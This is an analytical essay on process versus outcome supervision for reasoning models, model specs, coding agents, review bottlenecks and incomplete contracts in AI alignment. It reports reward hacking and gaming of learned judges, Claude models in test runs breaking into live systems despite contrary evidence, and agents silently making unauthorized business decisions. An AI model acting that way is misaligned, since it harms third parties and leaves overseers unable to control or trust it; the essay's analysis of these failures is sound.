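*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on school maths problems. The researchers counted wrong answers and had people check the reasoning behind correct ones. In some versions, they used a second model's scores to help choose among 96 attempts at each problem.

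| What the model learned from | Judge | Wrong answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | None | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | None | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

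Models that learned from final answers got almost as many answers right as models that learned from human solutions, but their reasoning was more often faulty. This matters if the model is a tutor, because a student needs a correct explanation as well as a correct answer. But the figures for reasoning are very uncertain. The 12.4% figure could be as low as 2.1% or as high as 22.8%, depending on whether both reviewers had to find a mistake or only one.

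The judges trained on final-answer labels gave scores that agreed more closely with people's labels for the steps than with the final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their data, but it shows that outcome supervision can sometimes teach a model to recognise good steps.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers trained a judge to estimate the probability that each step was correct. The judge's score for a solution is the product of these probabilities, so one doubtful step can make the score low. For example, a solution whose four steps score 0.95, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.9 gets about 0.32.

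Choosing the highest-scoring solution gave the right answer to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the judge trained on steps reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a judge trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two judges had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both. Training on steps still gave better results at every amount of data they tried.

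These models are old now, and the study tested only how well a judge could choose between finished solutions. The researchers deliberately didn't use the judge to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't settle which kind of reward is better for training such a model.

### Why training on checkable outcomes spread

The best-known reasoning models that followed relied on outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the breakthroughs of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 in mathematics to reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as comparing an answer with the known one. DeepSeek published its method in January 2025, and other developers soon adopted it.

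Labelling steps is expensive because it takes people who understand the mathematics, while a computer can check millions of final answers. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a way to estimate the labels automatically. The model finishes the problem several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer, so six successes out of eight give a score of 0.75. This costs less than human labelling, but it measures whether the model can still succeed from that point, so a wrong step may score well if the model often corrects the mistake later.

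Learned judges of steps also typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in two standard collections, according to findings cited in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025). *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that a learned judge is opaque and that a model can learn to game it. Automatic checks of the final answer had removed both problems from grading outcomes, but using a learned judge to grade steps brings them back.

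Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* described training as a search for programs that meet an objective. Karpathy has also made the broader claim that "If a task/job is verifiable, then it is optimizable" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He sets three conditions. It must be possible to start a new attempt, make many attempts, and reward each one automatically. Speeding up a checkout meets all three, because a team can restore the old code, run a benchmark in minutes, and use the measured time as the reward. Password storage fails the third, because no automatic test can show that a future thief will be unable to recover the passwords. A ten-year design fails the second as well, because each attempt takes ten years.

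Karpathy's conditions overlap with Ouchi's case for outcome control, but Karpathy also requires that attempts be easy to repeat. A boutique, for example, can measure a season's sales but can't rerun the season many times. Even under these conditions, a check that omits part of the intent can lead to reward hacking. Hu and colleagues say that verifiable rewards are easier to audit than people's preferences but aren't necessarily complete, reliable or impossible to game.

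Stating only the outcome also has limits on long tasks. Hu and colleagues study agents that use a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A task can take 50 to 200 steps, and the reward is typically sparse, as when a robot is rewarded only for reaching its target. If a 100-step run fails because of one wrong click at step 40, the reward doesn't identify that click. Judging each click is also difficult, because whether it was right often depends on what happens later.

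One response is to check steps with ordinary code instead of a learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives each building block of a program a contract based on the type of data it should accept and return. If a step should return a list of dates, for example, code can check that it did, without anyone labelling the step. But a list of the wrong dates would pass if the code checked only the type. These checks work because each step has become a small goal with a measurable result, so they can be used only where someone can divide the task into such goals.

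### Rules and judgement in documents for AI models

AI companies make a similar choice when they write documents describing how their models should behave. They can use a fixed rule to decide in advance what the model will do, such as never helping anyone make a nerve agent, or they can instruct it to be helpful and avoid harm, and leave it to work out what that requires.

OpenAI's Model Spec combines the two approaches. Versions from late 2025 arrange instructions in levels of authority. Root rules, at the top, are mostly prohibitions, and neither developers nor users can override them. Guidelines, at the bottom, cover matters such as tone, and a model can set them aside when the context calls for it. OpenAI limits the root rules because they have to suit a very wide range of developers and users. In the first version, from May 2024, it explained that rules are for high-stakes situations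 where the potential harm is unacceptable, and that they're the wrong tool for many other conflicts, such as how to discuss controversial topics.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more explicitly on judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to spot, and that they are harder for a manipulative user to argue away. But rules can't cover every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Anthropic also worries that a narrow rule could teach a model the wrong general lesson. If it trained Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that didn't help the person, Claude might learn to put its own protection ahead of people's needs.

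Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets only a short list of absolute prohibitions, for cases where a mistake would be so serious that predictability matters more than flexibility. They restrict Claude's own actions and don't require it to bring about any outcome. For instance, Claude must never help with a biological attack, but the constitution doesn't make preventing all such attacks an absolute goal. A goal like that could seem to justify drastic action. Claude can obey every prohibition at once because it can always refuse.

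For everything else, Anthropic's approach resembles what Ouchi calls clan control, which he found in research laboratories and hospitals. These organisations select people carefully and train them in shared values because neither rules nor results are enough to judge their work. Under clan control, evaluation is slow and subtle, so an organisation can drift far off course before anyone corrects it. Developers who rely on a model's judgement have the same problem, and a single model may be talking to millions of people in the meantime.

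## How software work changes when people write goals and check results

Suppose a software change takes a team ten hours: four to decide what it should do, four to write the code and two to check it. If a coding agent does all the writing, six hours of human work remain, so the team can make changes about 1.7 times as fast. If checking then takes four hours instead of two, because the reviewers have to understand code that none of them wrote, the team is only 1.25 times as fast as before, however quickly the agent writes.

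This arithmetic underlies a common claim about coding agents, that when implementation takes little effort, deciding what to build and judging the result limit how much gets done. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, add that a company can buy more agents much faster than it can recruit and train people. If the claim is right, developers should produce more code, and work should pile up where people have to check it. Good evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports both predictions. There is much less evidence about deciding what to build, because most studies count finished pieces of work instead of hours.

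### How much more developers produce

In the best-known randomised trial, developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools (METR, 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own mature projects between February and June 2025. It started a larger trial that August, but more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made AI look less helpful than it was. METR thought it likely that AI helped developers more by early 2026, but called its data very weak evidence of how much more, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

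Later studies mostly count pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before someone merges them. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026. Over the next four months, these engineers merged about 24% more pull requests than predicted from colleagues who used neither tool (the plausible range is 14.5% to 33.7%). All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

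The most detailed study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. The researchers had fewer commercial ties, although one has since joined Microsoft. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the monthly average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer.

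AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month, and attributed a rise of about 1.5 times to the developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at once, so it's impossible to tell from the data whether AI caused it. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. This fits METR's finding of a slowdown on mature projects.

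The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Larger changes aren't necessarily more valuable. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical company would see.

### Three careful reviews a month

At the same company, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

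| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled.

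This looks like the effect of a fixed supply of human attention, but the target may also have contributed. It counted merged pull requests but not careful reviews, and the multitask model of pay predicts that people will neglect whatever their employer doesn't count. A silent approval isn't always careless, since the reviewer may have read the change and found nothing wrong. The company's records can't show how many approvals were merely an empty step, the problem described in Thoughtworks' *Human-in-the-loop theater*.

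Reviewing everything carefully would have taken a lot of time. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) reports that developers typically spend 10–15% of their time on code review. Reviewing twice as much code with the same care would therefore take 20–30%. Automated reviewers reduce this time but don't eliminate it, because developers still have to judge and resolve many of their comments.

### What happens to defects

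The evidence on defects is less consistent. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) covers a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. AI adoption was associated with faster but less stable software delivery, which roughly means more releases that fail or need unplanned fixes. DORA is a research programme at Google, which sells AI coding tools, so the finding on stability runs against Google's commercial interest.

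Companies that sell measurement tools report larger problems. One of them, Faros AI, benefits when managers worry about such problems. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that merged pull requests rose 98% but completed tasks rose only 21%, and that whole organisations did not get better at delivering software. These figures imply about 64% more pull requests per task, which is also a reason to distrust pull requests as a measure of output. By May 2026, Faros AI had data on 22,000 developers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that bugs per developer, incidents per pull request and review time had all grown several times faster than individual output in that data.

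He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, but the number of these pull requests rose because there were three times as many pull requests overall. That number matters more than the share to a customer who loses an order. The measure also misses faults nobody has noticed yet.

Averages may hide large differences between organisations. *Fragments* (2026), a post on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, cites data from DX, another seller of measurement tools, in which some organisations had twice as many customer incidents and others had half as many. One explanation, which DORA's researchers also favour, is that AI amplifies a team's existing habits. With agents, a team may fix more bugs or release more of them, depending on how good its tests are.

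### Two-thirds of a week at the whiteboard

Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes in *Why are good developers so wary of agentic development?* a week in which senior engineers, infrastructure consultants and product staff built an airline application without writing any code. They estimated that they spent about two-thirds of their time deciding what to build, working at a whiteboard to understand how airlines operate, draw boundaries between components and make plans for the agents. They spent the other third on the harness, including tests, architecture checks and the pipeline that builds and checks the software. The product specialist committed more feature code than any of the engineers.

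In *An Accidental Blackboard*, Edwards-Alexander (2026) describes how checks became a bottleneck. Ten engineers in Barcelona built a system that decides which flights a simulated airline should cancel and which crews it should replace when something goes wrong. They told their agents to commit changes continually, and the agents began using the plans stored with the code to see what other agents had finished. But the constant changes overloaded the build pipeline. When the engineers told the agents to share their work less often, the agents stopped getting steady updates on each other's work.

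Laycock reports that the application ran but the build was often red, meaning its automatic checks had failed. People who see a red build every day stop investigating it and can miss a real fault.

The two-thirds to one-third split is a rough estimate from one experiment, which Thoughtworks ran twice with different teams. A new system also needs more design than a small change to an old one. Thoughtworks sells advice on this kind of work, although Laycock's main point is a caution that nobody has yet run a system built this way for years and changed it many times.

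Martinelli (2026), in *Good Developers Are Not Wary. They Are Asking the Right Questions*, replies that detailed specifications already answer many of Laycock's questions. In his method, the build keeps failing while the code disagrees with a test derived from the specification, and the agent is not allowed to change the test. Martinelli sells training in this method. He agrees with Laycock that long experience in production is lacking, and his own method would need that experience as evidence too.

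Producing more doesn't necessarily make the work better for the person doing it. In *The nature of my job has completely changed*, Smith (2026) describes generating tested code far faster than before by writing very specific requirements and reviewing the results. Smith dislikes the change because four hours of reading and checking feel like six, and writing code had been the enjoyable part. But Smith can't go back, because colleagues who use AI would now produce more than Smith could without it. An engineer in the Microsoft survey also wrote of never going back, but because the tools made work feel much more productive. The survey's 609 respondents had attended an internal event about the tools, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most.

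### Questions nobody asks any more

Wang and Liu describe an order system that marks an order "cancelled" if the customer cancels it or if payment doesn't arrive in time. The company decides to mark the second group "expired" instead. A coding agent could make this change in minutes, but the company's decision doesn't specify what should happen when a payment arrives after the order has expired.

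A programmer making the change by hand might wonder about this and ask a colleague who handles payments. The answer would become a requirement, even if nobody had thought of it before. An agent may choose a rule without asking, and then nobody learns that there was a choice to make.

Code review used to catch some of these cases. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human inspection, but it also cites research showing that human reviewers mostly write style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent. An agent can correct style and ask about intent, but someone who knows the intent has to answer.

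The researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls the missing record of goals and reasons "intent debt". It differs from technical debt, meaning shortcuts in the code, and cognitive debt, meaning the team's loss of understanding. Intent debt gets harder to fix over time. If the company adds the label "expired" today, someone will eventually want to know how many of last year's customers cancelled their own orders. The old records are marked only "cancelled", so that person may have to guess.

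People disagree about whether code review is the right defence. In a September 2026 post in *Rachel's Ramblings*, Laycock responds to Brian Houck of DX, who values review as a way for teams to share knowledge. Laycock accepts that intent debt is a real problem but would have teams talk before anyone builds anything, by working in pairs or designing as a group. People would then review only exceptions, such as changes that affect security.

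Discussing requirements before the code is written saves work, because nobody has to throw away finished code. But people may not think of a case such as late payments until they see the program, and if nobody writes down a whiteboard discussion, later programmers still can't look up what the code was meant to do. Martinelli's method labels each test with the requirement it checks, so a programmer can trace code back to its purpose years later, but only if somebody recorded the requirement.

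### A second loop after release

People will discover some missing requirements only when the software is in use. Krentsel and colleagues propose a second loop for finding and repairing them. The first loop revises only the program (P), while the second also lets people change the requirements (R), environment assumptions (M) and evaluator (E).

Suppose a customer pays for an expired order, and the shop keeps the money without sending anything. The second loop has five steps:

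1. Keep the evidence needed to reproduce the failure, such as the order, the payment messages and the version of the program.
2. Work out what was at fault.
3. Revise the faulty part and any safeguards around it.
4. Run the first loop again, so that the agent produces a program that passes the revised checks.
5. Release the new version gradually, with a limit on how many customers it can affect, conditions for stopping and a tested way to go back.

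The diagnosis matters because the same complaint can need very different repairs.

| What the team finds | At fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements say to refund late payments, but the program doesn't | P, and E for accepting it | Fix the program and add a test |
| The requirements don't mention late payments | R | Have someone with authority choose a rule, then add it and a test for it |
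| The team assumed that payments never arrive after the deadline | M | Correct the assumption, test late payments and set up an alert for them |
| The tests used a stand-in for the payment company that always replied at once | E, through a false assumption in M about how the tests resemble real use | Make the stand-in reply late as well |

In the second case, if the team fixed only the program, the next agent to rewrite it could bring the fault back without breaking any recorded requirement.

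A gradual release can start by running the new version on recorded orders, then on a copy of live orders, without affecting customers. The new version can then serve a small group of customers and finally everyone. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 orders a day and a fault affects one order in 1,000. A full release would harm about ten customers a day. Releasing to 1% of customers would harm about one every ten days, but the shop would have only an even chance of seeing the fault in the first week. A small release limits the damage but makes rare faults slower to find, so the shop also needs alerts that can detect a fault before a customer complains.

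Krentsel and colleagues apply their diagnosis to a real failure. In three of 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, Claude models doing hacking exercises reached the internet and broke into the live systems of three organisations. Their instructions said there was no internet access, but a partner had misconfigured the test environment. The false assumption of isolation was a model gap. The lack of an instruction to stop if the environment contradicted what the models had been told was a requirement gap. Fixing only the network would leave the models without that instruction the next time an assumption was false.

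The five steps draw on long-standing practice in safety and security engineering, but Krentsel and colleagues haven't tested whether the whole loop makes agent-written software safer. The loop also starts from evidence of a problem, so someone may have already suffered harm. When nobody is available to settle an open question, Krentsel and colleagues would limit the agent to actions that people can undo.

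### Ten reviewers reading the same page

A company with more code than its staff can check might add automated reviewers. Whether this helps depends on what is wrong with the code. Suppose that out of 100 faulty changes, 80 break a written requirement and 20 meet every written requirement but don't do what was intended. Each reviewer checks changes only against the written requirements, and independently catches 70% of those that break one.

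One reviewer would miss 24 of the 80 broken requirements and all 20 of the other faults. Three reviewers would miss about two broken requirements and the same 20 other faults. Ten reviewers would still miss those 20. If the requirements don't mention late payments, every reviewer can correctly report that the program meets the requirements, even if it handles late payments wrongly.

Real reviewers do a little better on the 20 than this calculation suggests, because language models know many things that aren't in the documents. A reviewer might well ask about late payments, for example. But Krentsel and colleagues warn that agents can't be relied on to apply such knowledge. Real reviewers do worse than calculated on the 80, because two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

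New evidence is more useful than another opinion. For example, a reviewer could find from last month's payment records that 40 payments arrived late, and a payments manager could say what should have happened to them. The reviewer could then use the records to correct M and the manager's decision to correct R.

### Contracts that can't cover everything

Economists have long studied a similar problem with contracts. No contract covers every case, because people can't foresee everything, detailed terms are expensive to write, and courts can't always verify what happened. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that it therefore matters who holds the residual rights of control, the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In their theory, the owner of an asset holds these rights.

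Suppose a shop hires a software firm under a contract that doesn't mention late payments. Handling them would be worth £6,000 to the shop and cost the firm £2,000. If the firm owns the code, it can refuse to make the change until the shop agrees a price. If they split the £4,000 gain equally, the shop pays £4,000. If the shop owns the code, it can hire any competent programmer for £2,000. A shop that expects to lose half of every such gain also has less reason to invest in using the software well.

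Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield applied this theory to AI in their 2018 paper *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They compare a reward function to a contract between a designer and a machine, and argue that the reward function will be incomplete for much the same reasons that contracts are. Human contracts still work fairly well because law and custom fill many of the gaps. Under English law, for example, a buyer must pay a reasonable price if a contract for goods doesn't set one.

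In one of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's examples, a robot gets a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. A human worker would walk round the vase, even with no mention of it in the employment contract, because the worker knows what an employer and the wider community would expect. They conclude that researchers should try to build AI that can work out these implied terms, rather than rely only on writing better rewards.

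Language models have made some progress on this since 2018, as Yang and colleagues' tests of unstated requirements showed. But custom settles only questions on which people broadly agree. Most people would say that a shop shouldn't keep money for an order it won't send, but custom doesn't settle whether the shop should refund the money or revive the order. An agent that guesses makes a business decision that nobody authorized it to make. A software firm would have raised the question, if only so that it could charge more, but an agent working towards a /goal overnight may decide without telling anyone.

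### Who answers for a gap

If someone has the right to decide what the requirements leave open, it makes sense for that person to answer for the decision. Wang and Liu focus on who may accept the risk that remains when a change goes live. In some companies one person can accept it for the whole system, while in others the managers responsible for orders and payments must both agree, and neither can overrule the other. Counting approvals doesn't distinguish these cases, because five approvers may all report to one person who can overrule them. Wang and Liu present this as a theory for others to test.

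A person's right to decide is of little use if the agent never asks them. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that an agent that has handled thousands of refunds below $100 should ask before paying its first refund of $1,000 or more. If the agent was instructed to ask and didn't, the agent and whoever supplied or configured it are at fault. If nobody told it to ask, the people who wrote its instructions are responsible for the omission.

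The people who diagnose a failure can therefore decide who is blamed, and they may have an interest in the answer. Anthropic described the break-ins by its models as "closer to a harness and operational failure than an AI model alignment failure". Krentsel and colleagues agree that the isolation failed, but also fault the models for continuing to treat real systems as part of the exercise despite evidence to the contrary. The partner, the people running the tests and the model's developer each had something to fix.

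Reviewers who are held responsible for changes also need enough time to check them. A reviewer whose load has doubled can't read every change as carefully as before, so naming them as accountable won't make the software safer. A manager who doubles the output target without adding review time has accepted some of the risk on the company's behalf, and should answer for it too.
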